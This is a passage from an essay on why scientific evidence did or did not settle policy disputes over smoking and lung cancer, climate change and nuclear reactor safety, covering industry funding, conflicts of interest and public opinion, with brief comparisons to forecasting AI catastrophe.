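In 1959, Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues answered both objections in *Smoking and lung cancer* (reprinted in 2009). If Berkson was right, the gap in death rates between smokers and nonsmokers should have narrowed during each study as the initial difference in health wore off. Instead, the gap in lung cancer deaths had grown, as Zwahlen (2009) recounts in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*.

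The answer to Fisher was a calculation of how strong a hidden cause would have to be. Suppose that smoking is harmless and that a gene multiplies the risk of lung cancer by r. Let p₁ be the share of smokers who carry the gene and p₀ the smaller share of non-smokers who do. The ratio of the smokers' cancer rate to the non-smokers' rate is then

$$\frac{1+(r-1)p_1}{1+(r-1)p_0} < \frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

For example, if 60% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers carry a gene that multiplies the risk by 10, smokers will have about 2.3 times as much lung cancer. However dangerous the gene, the ratio could never exceed 3, because the gene is only three times as common among smokers. The real ratio was about 9, so the gene would have to be more than nine times as common among smokers. For heavy smokers the ratio was about 60. Even if every heavy smoker carried the gene, fewer than one non-smoker in 60 could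 carry it, and nobody could name a gene or any other factor that fitted these figures.

A later study matched 36,975 heavy smokers with non-smokers who were similar in age, drinking habits, health and much else. *Stochastic Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies* (2026) reports that in 122 pairs exactly one person died of lung cancer, and that in 110 of those pairs it was the smoker. According to Zhang and Small (2026), in *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies*, a hidden gene would have to be at least five times as common among smokers to explain this result, even after a generous allowance for chance. They add that geneticists have since found variants of the kind Fisher proposed, which affect smoking and also raise the risk of lung cancer directly. But carrying two copies multiplies the odds of lung cancer by only about 1.7, which is much too weak an effect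 to explain the association.

### How honest was the early doubt?

Fisher had a conflict of interest. In July 1957, a minister told the UK Parliament that Fisher was a scientific consultant to the Tobacco Manufacturers Standing Committee, an industry body. Two days earlier, the *British Medical Journal* had published the first of his letters attacking the case against cigarettes. The version he later reprinted doesn't mention the consultancy.

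Fisher may have had motives besides money. Stolley notes in *When Genius Errs* that Fisher was a smoker as well as an industry consultant, and blames him for refusing to examine all the data. *How can a top scientist be so confidently wrong?* (2022), a blog post about Stolley's article, quotes Stolley as adding that Fisher had ideological objections to mass public health campaigns. This fits the letters, in which Fisher repeatedly complains about "propaganda" and compares the publicity against smoking to wartime publicity.

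Stolley also objects that Fisher never gathered data to follow up his theory. This is a little unfair, because the twin data did support half of it. Fisher did not test the other half, that the same genes cause lung cancer. Nor did he ask in these letters how strong the genetic effect would need to be, although few people were better equipped to work it out. He also emphasized a finding that lung cancer patients were slightly less likely than the comparison group to say they inhaled (62% against 67%). Doll and Hill had reported this difference themselves, but added that it disappeared when they compared the lung cancer patients with all the other patients and allowed for age and sex. In his 1958 letters, Fisher mentions only the first comparison.

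Still, doubt was reasonable for much of the 1950s. According to *Medicine and the Public*, a history of British smoking policy, earlier work linking cigarettes to lung cancer had carried little weight because many people did not accept statistical correlations as proof. Doll and Hill dealt well with interviewer bias but dismissed the possibility of a hidden common cause in half a sentence. Zwahlen thinks even Cornfield and colleagues could not strictly refute every objection, and that they succeeded by showing how much better the cigarette theory explained the evidence as a whole than its rivals did.

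Fisher may have believed everything he wrote. Whether or not he did, his objection was useful because Cornfield and colleagues had to replace an appeal to imagination with a calculation, which made the case against cigarettes much stronger. Other scientists could check Fisher's argument without knowing his motives, and once they had, his reputation was not enough to keep it credible.

### What the companies said and what they knew

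In December 1953, the heads of the largest US cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to plan a response to the bad news about smoking. They brought in John W. Hill, who ran the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* (Braun, Klingelhöfer and colleagues, 2024) says that Hill persuaded the companies to fund science instead of shunning it, and to use it to sow doubt. The companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee and announced it in an advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". The advertisement ran in more than 300 daily newspapers, according to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Universities and Tobacco*.

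The committee's scientific director said in a 1960 speech, *A Brief Review of the Smoking-Lung Cancer Theory* (Little, 1960), that it had given independent scientists about $3.5 million for research in six years. But its work was hard to separate from public relations. *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes*, the source notes for a book, describes a Hill & Knowlton newsletter with items such as "Lung Cancer Found in Non-Smoking Nuns". That item may well have been true, since non-smokers get lung cancer at about a ninth of the smokers' rate. It is a small example of the selective sharing that the propaganda model describes.

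In 1964 a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General reviewed the evidence. According to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, it had seven studies that followed people over time, in which smokers died of lung cancer at 10.8 times the rate of non-smokers, and 25 studies with designs like Doll and Hill's that pointed the same way. The committee rejected two American Tobacco Company studies that had found no extra deaths, and it had good reasons to do so whoever had paid for them. The studies compared tobacco workers, many of whom smoked, with the general population, which is less healthy on average than people with jobs because it includes people too ill to work. The company also had not recorded which of its workers smoked.

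Braun and colleagues write that as late as 1999 tobacco companies still maintained that the dangers of smoking were unproven, while some of their own scientists privately disagreed. Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri (2025) write in *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* that internal documents show the industry had known for decades that its products were addictive and caused cancer, and had kept some research under lawyers' control to hide the results.

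The contrast between private and public statements is the strongest evidence that interests drove the policy dispute, but it has to be interpreted carefully. A large company has no single private opinion, and a memo by a chemist doesn't show what the chief executive believed. Some executives probably persuaded themselves that their public position was true. But people who sincerely think a product is safe have little reason to hide research about it. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence … Clearing the Smoke* (Tan, Kyriss and Glantz, 2013) provides similar evidence. Work on a "safe" cigarette slowed in the 1980s, partly for technical reasons and partly because industry lawyers feared that success would create legal liability for the companies' other brands.

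Decision thresholds help explain why evidence had so little effect on the companies. In the earlier example of a developer and a bystander, both would suffer if the danger were real. But a cigarette company's customers get the cancer, and the company bears only a small part of the loss until courts or governments intervene. If restrictions would cost the company 20 and save it a loss of 10, its threshold is 200%, so it would oppose them even if it were certain that cigarettes kill.

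### Did conclusions follow funding?

The clearest test comes from the later dispute over whether secondhand smoke is harmful. In *Why review articles on the health-effects of passive smoking reach different conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) collected 106 reviews published from 1980 to 1995. Reviews suit this test because reviewers writing at about the same time can read the same studies. Two trained assessors judged the quality of each review without knowing who had written it or what Barnes and Bero hoped to find out.

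Of 106 reviews of the health effects of passive smoking, 39 concluded that it was not harmful, and authors with tobacco industry links had written 29 of those. A BMJ news item, *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, reported that these 29 made up 94% of the industry-linked reviews, which implies that about 31 reviews had industry links and about 75 did not.

| Authors of the review | Reviews | Found passive smoking not harmful | Share |
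| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linked to the tobacco industry | 31 | 29 | 94% |
| Not linked | 75 | 10 | 13% |

Barnes and Bero then controlled for each review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status. Only industry links helped to predict the conclusion, with an odds ratio of 88.4. The BMJ item described this as industry-linked authors being 88 times more likely to find no harm, but an odds ratio compares odds, not probabilities. The share of reviews that found no harm was about seven times as high among those with industry links (94% against 13%). The odds ratio is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.4 to 476.5, because only two of the industry-linked reviews found harm, though even the low end is a very large effect.

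The result can't show how the gap arose. Barnes and Bero counted authors as linked to the industry if they had taken its money or joined in activities it sponsored, so part of the gap may have arisen because the industry chose authors who already doubted the danger. Three quarters of the articles did not disclose their funding, which gave readers little chance to allow for industry links.

Ten reviewers with no known links to the industry also found no harm from passive smoking, so doubt about it was not absurd. In *Passive smoking*, Peto and Doll (1986) called the evidence "equivocal", although they thought it supported restrictions on smoking in public places. They also described what happened to an honest study that the industry had funded with proper safeguards. The study estimated that living with a smoker raised a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer by about 10%, but it had data on only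 47 married non-smokers with the disease, so the true risk could have been anywhere from half the normal risk to more than double it. *The Times* reported "no significant danger" and put the number of people in the study at over 12,000. Three days later, an industry body sent the article to every Member of Parliament.

### What took taxes, lawsuits and laws

*Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist* (Kinlen, 2005) reports that 80% of British men smoked in 1950 and fewer than 30% did by 2005. *Tobacco smoking and the British doctors' cohort* attributes much of this fall to Doll's early findings, and it is hard to see why so many smokers would have quit, or why any government would have acted, if nobody had known that cigarettes were deadly. But taxes, warnings and advertising bans were introduced over the same decades, so we can't tell from the fall what effect information had on its own.

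Price affected how much people smoked. Doll and Hill mention that many people cut down sharply when Britain raised its tobacco duty in 1947, though they often drifted back within months. This was three years before the study that gave smokers a medical reason to cut down. Economists usually estimate that a 10% rise in price reduces cigarette consumption in rich countries by about 4%.

British governments were slow to use the law. The Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for doctors, published its first report on smoking in 1962, but according to Gilmore and colleagues, British governments relied mostly on voluntary agreements with the industry for three decades. A 1972 agreement let cigarette packs carry "health hints" such as advice to leave a long stub. Health warnings became compulsory only in 1991, because of a European directive that the British government had opposed, and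 they covered 6% of the pack. Governments had interests too, and Berridge argues in *The policy response to the smoking and lung cancer connection* that the financial importance of tobacco helped to shape Britain's first response in the 1950s.

In the United States, Congress required a mild warning on cigarette packs from 1966 and banned broadcast advertising from 1971. The Food and Drug Administration claimed authority over tobacco in 1996, but the companies challenged it in court and won in 2000. Congress gave the agency that authority in 2009, 45 years after the Surgeon General's report.

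Lawsuits raised the cost of selling a harmful product and forced companies to hand over documents, neither of which research could do. From 1994, US states sued the industry to recover what they had spent on treating sick smokers. In the earlier example, if expected damages raise the loss that a company would avoid from 10 to 40, its threshold falls from 200% to 50%, and evidence can start to matter.

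Liggett, the smallest of the major US cigarette companies, provides close to a pure test of whether public positions depend on interests. In March 1997 it settled with 22 states and admitted that smoking causes cancer and is addictive. The evidence on lung cancer had hardly changed that year, but Liggett's legal position had. The states required the admission as part of the deal, so it doesn't show what Liggett's managers had believed before. It does show that the consequences of denial had helped to determine the company's public position.

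In the 1998 Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states, the largest tobacco companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, accept limits on marketing and make internal documents public. The companies raised cigarette prices to cover the payments, so the settlement also worked like a tax. According to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke*, the states also forced the industry to close its research council, the successor to the 1954 committee. In a separate case in 2006, federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking. She ordered them to publish corrections, which appeals delayed until 2017.

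### From partnership to exclusion

The documents changed how public health officials dealt with the industry. Gilmore and colleagues cite a 1989 planning document for a major British-based company, which showed that tobacco companies knew voluntary agreements did not work. The companies supported them to head off binding rules and to gain credibility with governments. Other documents showed that programmes to discourage young people from smoking, which companies often ran together with governments, were meant to prevent regulation.

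The documents suggested that the companies had used meetings about the evidence for delay, so there was less reason to meet with them than if they had merely been mistaken. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, which countries began to negotiate in the 1990s, therefore declares a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry's interests and public health. Its Article 5.3 requires governments to protect health policy from the industry, mainly by keeping companies out of policymaking. Some universities now refuse tobacco money, and some journals refuse to publish research that tobacco companies have paid for.

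Gilmore and colleagues credit this exclusion with much of the later progress. They may overstate its effect, because by their own account binding rules in Britain began to multiply after 1991, four years before the first research on internal documents appeared. Exclusion also has a drawback, since companies know a great deal about their own products. Gilmore and colleagues accept that officials may need to consult the companies about how to carry out a policy.

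Tan and colleagues' archival research shows why officials were wary even of offers of information. In 1999 the Food and Drug Administration asked the Institute of Medicine, a respected advisory body, how to judge products that might be less harmful than ordinary cigarettes. Philip Morris offered its expertise, and lawyers vetted what industry scientists told the committee. One of the report's peer reviewers came from a law firm that represented the industry. The companies were pleased with the final report, though Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the committee might have reached the same conclusions without the companies' involvement.

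### Was tobacco an unusually easy case?

Tobacco may be a poor guide to other disputes because its harm was easy to measure. Millions of people smoked and millions did not, so researchers could count the deaths in each group. The difference was so large that few hidden causes could explain it.

The argument over passive smoking shows how much this helped. Peto and Doll put the extra lung cancer risk suggested by most studies at 20% to 50%. By Cornfield and colleagues' reasoning, a hidden cause could in principle explain a 20% increase if it were only a little more than 1.2 times as common among people who lived with smokers. A few smokers who claimed to be non-smokers could also distort the result. Most scientists accepted the danger anyway, partly because the same smoke was known to cause cancer in smokers. But in 2003 the BMJ editorial *Effect of passive smoking on health* still described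 the impact as under dispute. A more recent review, *Health effects associated with exposure to secondhand smoke*, reaffirms the harm but calls the supporting evidence weak.

A second reason for caution is that cigarettes had few defenders apart from the companies and their customers. This is less convincing for the early years, when four fifths of British men were customers and governments depended on the revenue. But smokers were also the main victims, and hardly anyone argued that the world needed more cigarettes. Once the documents were public, officials could exclude the industry without losing many allies or giving up a product they thought society needed.

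The measurement problem is harder to overcome. Researchers needed data on tens of thousands of deaths to show that smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer about ninefold, and they have no comparable data on AI catastrophes because none has happened.

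## Why did climate politics stay divided after the science converged?

In 1997 American Democrats and Republicans hardly differed over climate change. Gallup found that 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans thought the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 the figures were 76% and 42%. Over the same period scientists came closer to agreement. In 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, reported a "discernible human influence" on the climate, and in 2001 it attributed most of the warming of the previous 50 years to human activities.

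Cook and colleagues (2013) measured scientific agreement by rating the abstracts of 11,944 papers on climate change. About two thirds took no position on the cause of the warming, and 97% of the rest attributed it to humans. Critics objected that this figure leaves out most of the papers, but someone writing about coral or crop yields has little reason to restate the cause. A later review of papers from 2012 onwards put agreement above 99%.

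Evidence also changed the mind of at least one prominent sceptic. The physicist Richard Muller doubted the temperature records and re-examined them with a team partly funded by a foundation of Charles Koch, whose company has large oil interests. In 2012 Muller announced that humans were almost entirely responsible for the warming. The view that evidence drives disagreement therefore fits the scientists fairly well, but it doesn't explain why voters split.

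### What Exxon's scientists wrote and what the advertisements said

Researchers have compared private and public statements most thoroughly for Exxon, which merged with Mobil in 1999 to form ExxonMobil. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) collected every global temperature projection they could find in documents by the company's scientists from 1977 to 2003. They found 16, in seven internal memos and five peer-reviewed papers. They counted a projection as accurate if the difference between the projected and observed trends was within the uncertainties.

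Ten of the 16 projections passed. The share ranged from 63% to 83%, depending on whether scenarios were counted separately and whether wrong guesses about future emissions were corrected. The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as academic and government models of the time.

Wide error bars make this test easier to pass. An internal Exxon briefing from 1982 included a graph of future warming that proved quite accurate in 2019, but the projection wasn't certain when it was made, and the briefing also said there was no unambiguous evidence that the earth was warming yet. To judge whether the company misled anyone, we need to know what its scientists believed at the time and what the public heard.

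In *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, Supran and Oreskes (2017) classified 187 documents, including 36 "advertorials", paid advertisements in the style of editorials, from *The New York Times*. The table shows the documents that took a position on whether climate change is real and caused by humans.

| Type of document | Took a position | Acknowledged it | Expressed only doubt judged unreasonable |
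| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peer-reviewed | 47 | 83% | 2% |
| Internal | 20 | 80% | 0–5% |
| Advertorials | 26 | 12% | 81% |

The figure for internal documents depends on whether early doubts are counted. Supran and Oreskes excluded doubts about whether warming was happening if they dated from 1990 or earlier, and doubts about the human role if they dated from 1995 or earlier, because the IPCC had not yet reached those conclusions. If these doubts are counted, only 17% of the internal documents acknowledged human-caused warming without expressing doubt, while 61% combined acknowledgement with doubt. Nearly all the internal documents were also written before the advertorials, so the two groups reflect the science at different stages.

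The company's peer-reviewed papers are a better comparison because they contradicted advertorials from the same years. In 1997, two years after the IPCC's statement, nine advertorials promoted doubt. According to one, scientists could not predict with certainty whether temperatures would rise. A 2000 advertorial used a graph of past temperatures in the Sargasso Sea to suggest that recent warming was natural. The scientist who had produced the data called this "very misleading", since temperatures in one part of the Atlantic are weak evidence of temperatures across the planet.

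This resembles the selective sharing in the propaganda model, except that the company selected from its own research. Its scientists reported both a likely danger and the uncertainties, but its advertorials presented mostly the uncertainties. Executives also emphasized the uncertainties. According to Fortune (2023), Exxon's chief executive Lee Raymond said in 1999 that climate projections relied on "completely unproven climate models" or "sheer speculation".

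### Exxon's reply

The charge against ExxonMobil is that it told newspaper readers something different from what its scientists were publishing. The company told Scientific American that its understanding had developed along with that of other scientists, and it points out that it published much of its research. Both points are largely right. Supran and Oreskes accept the company's description of its internal and scientific documents, and the projection with the highest accuracy score appeared in a public 1985 publication. But publishing in scientific journals doesn't answer the charge about what the company told newspaper readers.

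Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice president, made more specific objections in 2020. As Inside Climate News reported in *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research*, he complained that the 2017 study compared Mobil's advertisements with Exxon's documents, and that it took the advertisements from a small collection compiled by Greenpeace. The first objection matters because Exxon and Mobil were still separate companies in 1997.

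Supran and Oreskes (2020), in *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*, answered by widening their check to 1,448 advertisements and a 1983 Mobil report. The Mobil report called the severity of the effects uncertain, but it described the danger of coastal cities flooding and warned that public concern might lead to restrictions on fossil fuels. Supran and Oreskes concluded that Exxon and Mobil had each misled the public before they merged, and that ExxonMobil had continued to do so.

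Both sides had conflicts of interest. ExxonMobil paid for a critical review of the 2017 study, and Swarup cited it without disclosing the payment. The Rockefeller Family Fund helped pay for the study, and ExxonMobil's *Understanding the #ExxonKnew controversy* (2021) notes that the fund had also raised its concerns about the company with state attorneys general. Oreskes had said publicly in 2015 that Exxon deliberately misled people. These are good reasons to check the study's classifications, which anyone can do because the documents are public, but they don't make the advertisements any more accurate.

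ExxonMobil also won a New York court case in 2019, as *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s* mentions, but by the time of the trial the case concerned what the company had told investors about the cost of future climate rules.

A later episode suggests that private and public positions could differ on policy too. ExxonMobil had publicly supported a carbon tax since 2009. In 2021 Greenpeace released a secretly recorded interview in which an ExxonMobil lobbyist said that the tax would never happen and that supporting it gave the company a talking point. The chief executive disowned the remarks. One lobbyist's remarks don't establish the company's position, but they give outsiders reason to be careful about treating support for an unlikely policy as a change of mind.

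### Who paid for organised doubt?

Conservative think tanks spread much of the doubt about climate science. *Foundations of climate change denial* traces the organised campaign to 1992, when the Rio Earth Summit put global environmental problems on the political agenda and the recent collapse of the Soviet Union had left some right-wing activists looking for a new cause. It adds that the think tanks helped industry defeat the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty to limit emissions, in the United States.

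Brulle, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *Obstructing action*, traced the funding of 128 organisations that opposed climate action. These received $9.77 billion between 2003 and 2018, but most of them also worked on taxes, health care and other subjects. To estimate how much went to climate work, the researchers sorted more than 615,000 documents from the organisations' websites by topic and assumed that spending followed the same proportions. They arrived at about $36 million of the $616 million contributed each year.

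That is a small sum for an industry as large as oil, though selective sharing doesn't cost much. It's also unclear how much of the money came from the industry. Brulle and colleagues could not identify the source of 74% of contributions. The largest known donors were conservative family foundations, including those of the Scaife, Bradley and Koch families, and two funds that hide their donors' names. Some of these donors had oil interests, but they also supported other free-market causes, so their climate grants could reflect profit, ideology or both.

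Farrell (2016) looked for signs of corporate influence by mapping 4,556 people with ties to 164 sceptical organisations. He then measured by computer how closely the organisations' writing resembled news coverage and political speech. Organisations with ties to ExxonMobil or the Koch foundations were more central in the network, and their writing was closer to news coverage and political speech. In a companion study, Farrell found that organisations with corporate funding were also more likely to produce polarising material.

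These results show that funding and influence were correlated, but not that funding caused influence, because companies may have chosen organisations that were already prominent and already agreed with them. Nobody has studied climate think tanks the way Barnes and Bero studied reviews of passive smoking, where assessors could control for the quality of each review. *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change* tried to link particular donors to particular claims, but had only 14 observations after matching the data. The comparison of Exxon's public and private statements counts against the company, but the evidence that conclusions followed funding is weaker for climate than for tobacco.

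### Why knowing more science didn't bring people together

Company interests can explain why someone paid for an advertisement, but not why millions of people with no oil shares believed it. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argued that people were protecting their standing in a group. One voter's opinion has no noticeable effect on the climate, but a voter who disagrees with friends and neighbours about it may lose their respect. So it can make sense for each person to believe what the group believes, even if everyone ends up worse off. Alexander gives a similar reason for doubting that material interests drive ordinary political opinions.

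Kahan and colleagues (2012) tested whether ignorance caused the dispute in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks*. They asked 1,540 US adults to rate the risk from climate change, and measured their knowledge of basic science, skill with numbers and cultural values. If ignorance were the cause, people who scored higher on science and numeracy should have been more worried and closer to agreement. Instead they were very slightly less worried on average, and further apart. Concern rose a little with the scores among people who favoured equality and collective action, but fell among those who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom.

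Drummond and Fischhoff (2017) found a similar pattern in a different national survey. Better-educated Americans were more divided by politics over climate change, and by politics or religion over human evolution and stem cell research. They were not more divided over genetically modified food, so education doesn't polarise people about science in general.

Such surveys show a correlation and don't establish that people use their knowledge to defend their group. Well-informed people may know more about what their party thinks, or may have read more selective material from sources they trust, which can mislead even people who reason well. Kahan also reported an experiment in which people who were better with numbers interpreted gun-control data with more bias. But Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no link between numerical ability and politically biased reasoning in a large sample of Americans.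 The finding that informed people are more divided has therefore held up better than Kahan's explanation for it.

Conservative values don't inevitably lead to climate scepticism either. Hornsey, Harris and Fielding (2018) compared 25 countries and found that the link between ideology and scepticism was stronger and more consistent in the United States than in any other, and weak in most of the rest. Something about American politics seems to have tied the issue to people's identities. The organised campaign may be one cause, and news coverage may be another. *The ideological divide and climate change opinion* cites a comparison of newspapers in 2001 and 2007 in which two leading US papers used twice as much language suggesting uncertainty as two Spanish ones.

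Interests and identity would then be parts of the same explanation. A company or donor with a stake could help turn an opinion into a sign of party loyalty, and people would then defend it without being paid. The Gallup figures fit this account, because American conservatives already held similar values in 1997, when the parties still agreed. The figures also fit a simpler account, in which voters followed their party's leaders after the fight over Kyoto.

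### Does it help to tell people that scientists agree?

Other researchers thought many people were wrong about what scientists believed, and that correcting this would change their other beliefs. Van der Linden and colleagues (2015) told Americans that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Participants' estimates of the agreement rose by about 13 percentage points, among Republicans as well as Democrats. The researchers called belief in this agreement a "gateway belief" because people who raised their estimates also tended to become more worried and more supportive of action.

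Kahan replied that the message had barely changed anything except the estimate. People who repeat a number they have just read haven't necessarily accepted it. He had also found that Americans on both sides who did well on science questions could usually say what climate scientists believed, even if they rejected it.

In the largest replication, Večkalov and colleagues (2024) tested the message on 10,527 people in 27 countries. The message improved people's estimates of the consensus by 0.47 standard deviations, but strengthened their belief in human-caused climate change by only about 0.06. If we picked at random one person who had seen the message and one who hadn't, the first would have the more accurate estimate about 63% of the time, but the stronger belief only about 52% of the time. The message had no clear direct effect on support for public action.

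Both camps can claim some support from this. The message corrected a real mistake and did not backfire among conservatives, though a strong version of Kahan's theory might predict that it would. But it hardly changed people's views about policy. Hearing the same thing for years from trusted people might do more than reading one sentence in a survey, but polling gives little reason to expect so. Pew found that 23% of US Republicans called climate change a major threat in 2022, almost the same share as ten years earlier, while the share of Democrats rose from 58% to 78%.

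### Economists who agreed on the science

Some of the sharpest disagreement about climate policy was between people who accepted the same science and had no obvious financial stake in the answer. In 2006 Nicholas Stern, in a review for the British government, called for large and immediate cuts in emissions. William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on the economics of climate change, favoured a carbon tax that would start low and rise over time. Much of the difference came from the discount rate, which sets how much less a dollar of future damage counts than a dollar today. Both used the rule

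$$r = d + ng$$

Here r is the discount rate, g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and d is the rate at which we discount people's welfare just because it lies in the future. The term n measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If n is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and if n is 2, it is worth a quarter as much.

Stern set d at 0.1% to allow for the chance that humanity would not survive, and otherwise counted future people the same as present ones. With n at 1 and growth at 1.3%, his discount rate was 1.4%. Nordhaus set d at 1.5%, n at 2 and growth at 2%, which gives 5.5%. The two middle rows of the table swap Stern's and Nordhaus's growth forecasts to separate the effect of facts from the effect of values.

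| Choice of d and n | Growth forecast | Discount rate | Value today of $1 of damage in 100 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stern's | Stern's, 1.3% | 1.4% | 25 cents |
| Stern's | Nordhaus's, 2% | 2.1% | 12.5 cents |
| Nordhaus's | Stern's, 1.3% | 4.1% | 1.8 cents |
| Nordhaus's | Nordhaus's, 2% | 5.5% | 0.5 cents |

Accepting Nordhaus's growth forecast would have halved Stern's figure, while accepting Nordhaus's d and n instead would have cut it by a factor of almost 14. Suppose a precaution costs 5 cents today for each dollar of damage it would prevent in 100 years. Stern would take it if the damage were more than 20% likely, but Nordhaus would refuse even if the damage were certain. No climate model could settle that disagreement. In practice Nordhaus still supported a carbon tax, partly because much of the damage comes sooner.

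Nordhaus chose his numbers to match the returns people actually earn on investments, not to express how much future people matter. Money invested at 5.5% grows about 211-fold in a century, so he argued that society could do more for its descendants by investing elsewhere than by making expensive early emissions cuts. Stern answered that market returns reflect choices living people make for themselves, in which future generations have no part. Evidence on investment returns is relevant to this dispute, but whether those returns should settle it is an ethical question.

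Specialists are somewhat less divided than this example suggests. Drupp and colleagues (2018) surveyed about 200 economists who had published on discounting and found that the median recommendation was 2% and that most would accept a rate between 1% and 3%. Even within that range, a dollar of damage in 100 years could be worth anywhere from 5 to 37 cents today.

### The endangerment finding

In the United States, much federal climate regulation depended on a single scientific judgement. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants under the Clean Air Act, and in 2009 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that they endanger public health and welfare. This "endangerment finding" required the agency to limit emissions from new vehicles and supported its later rules for power plants.

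The Trump administration proposed to repeal the finding in July 2025, using legal and scientific arguments. The scientific arguments drew on a report written for the Department of Energy by five researchers known for doubting mainstream conclusions. In September the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate and that the evidence for it had since become stronger.

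In February 2026 the EPA repealed the finding anyway, together with its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. It based the final decision on the argument that the Clean Air Act does not let it regulate vehicle emissions to address global climate change. States and environmental groups challenged the repeal in court. Scientific criticism may be part of why the agency dropped its weaker arguments from the final version, but it didn't change the policy, and stronger evidence of warming would not refute a claim about what Congress authorised.

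The repeal did not serve every polluter's interests. In 2011 the Supreme Court had blocked a federal lawsuit against power companies over their emissions because Congress had given the EPA authority over those emissions. If the EPA lacks that authority, companies may lose that protection from lawsuits, so some of them had a reason to prefer regulation.

### Did cheaper clean energy change minds?

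The financial stakes of climate policy changed much faster than the evidence about warming. Electricity from new large solar plants became about 90% cheaper worldwide between 2010 and 2023. If opposition to climate policy came mainly from its cost, that opposition should have weakened as costs fell.

Texas, which Republicans have governed throughout this period, produces more wind power than any other state. In 2025 its senate passed several bills to restrict wind and solar projects, but they failed in the lower house after landowners and businesses objected. The landowners were defending their income, which they could do without changing their minds about climate science.

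National politics changed less. In August 2024, 18 Republican members of the House of Representatives asked their leaders not to fully repeal the clean energy tax credits Congress had passed in 2022, because companies had already invested in their districts. In July 2025, every one of them who was still in the House voted for a law that phased out the credits for wind and solar. Their stated position had shifted with their districts' interests, but they still voted with their party.

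The share of Republican voters who wanted more solar farms fell from 84% in 2020 to 61% in 2025, according to Pew, even as solar power got cheaper. Group loyalty explains this better than opposition to subsidies does, since Democrats had made clean energy a central part of their programme during those years. Lower costs strengthen the case for ending subsidies, but they don't give people who oppose subsidies a reason to stop wanting more solar farms.

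## Why could evidence not settle the dispute over nuclear safety?

When Americans began to argue about reactor safety in the late 1960s, no large commercial reactor had ever melted down. Researchers could count smokers' deaths and measure the warming of the planet, but they could only calculate how likely a reactor disaster was. Americans were therefore arguing about calculations, as people who forecast AI catastrophe do now.

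The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who ran the government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, used the term "trans-scientific" in *Science and Trans-Science* (1972) for factual questions that scientists can ask but can't answer in practice. To measure a yearly accident rate of about 1 in 100,000 directly, engineers might have to run 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. To check whether a small dose of radiation raises the mutation rate in mice by half a percent, biologists would need about eight billion mice. The two longest disputes about nuclear safety, over meltdowns and low doses of radiation, involved questions of this kind.

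### The cooling hearings

Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the fuel can melt unless an emergency system floods it in time. As reactors grew during the 1960s, engineers lost confidence that the surrounding building could contain a molten core, so safety came to depend heavily on emergency cooling. In 1970 and 1971 engineers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a model reactor with a core nine inches high, and most of the emergency water escaped through the break.

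The model was too small to show what would happen in a real plant. The Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated the industry, issued interim rules that relied mainly on computer calculations. Opponents of new plants objected, with technical help from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The commission then held a national hearing from January 1972 to July 1973.

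Some of the most damaging testimony came from scientists at laboratories that the commission paid for. Philip Rittenhouse of Oak Ridge named about 30 experts who shared his doubts. Weinberg, who supported nuclear power and had helped invent the kind of reactor in question, told the commission's chairman that he distrusted elaborate calculations that nobody had checked with full-scale experiments. These scientists had more to lose than to gain by speaking up. Weinberg, who lost his job in 1973, later recalled a powerful congressman telling him that if he was worried about reactor safety, it might be time to leave nuclear energy.

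In December 1973 the commission tightened the rules a little, lowering the highest permitted temperature of the fuel's metal casing from 2,300°F to 2,200°F. Its critics wanted much stricter rules. Better experiments began only in 1978, when the Idaho engineers simulated pipe breaks in a small working reactor. The fuel stayed cooler than the official calculations had predicted, and in 1988 the regulator let companies use more realistic calculations. Evidence eventually answered much of the original question, but by then people were arguing about other ways a reactor could fail.

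### A regulator that promoted the industry

A 1954 law required the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage nuclear power and to regulate it, which gave its officials a stake in finding reactors safe. In 1957 the commission published an estimate that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people. A 1965 update raised the figure to as many as 45,000, but the commission didn't release the update until 1973.

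An internal exchange from 1972 shows how the two jobs could get mixed up. Stephen Hanauer, a senior safety adviser, suggested discouraging a compact type of containment building because he thought it had too many disadvantages. Joseph Hendrie, another official, found the suggestion attractive but warned that reversing such a widely accepted policy "could well be the end of nuclear power". The commission kept approving the design. Hendrie may have thought that it was safe enough and that a change would cost too much, which is a legitimate judgement for a policymaker. But the public did not know that the industry's future had been a factor in a decision about safety.

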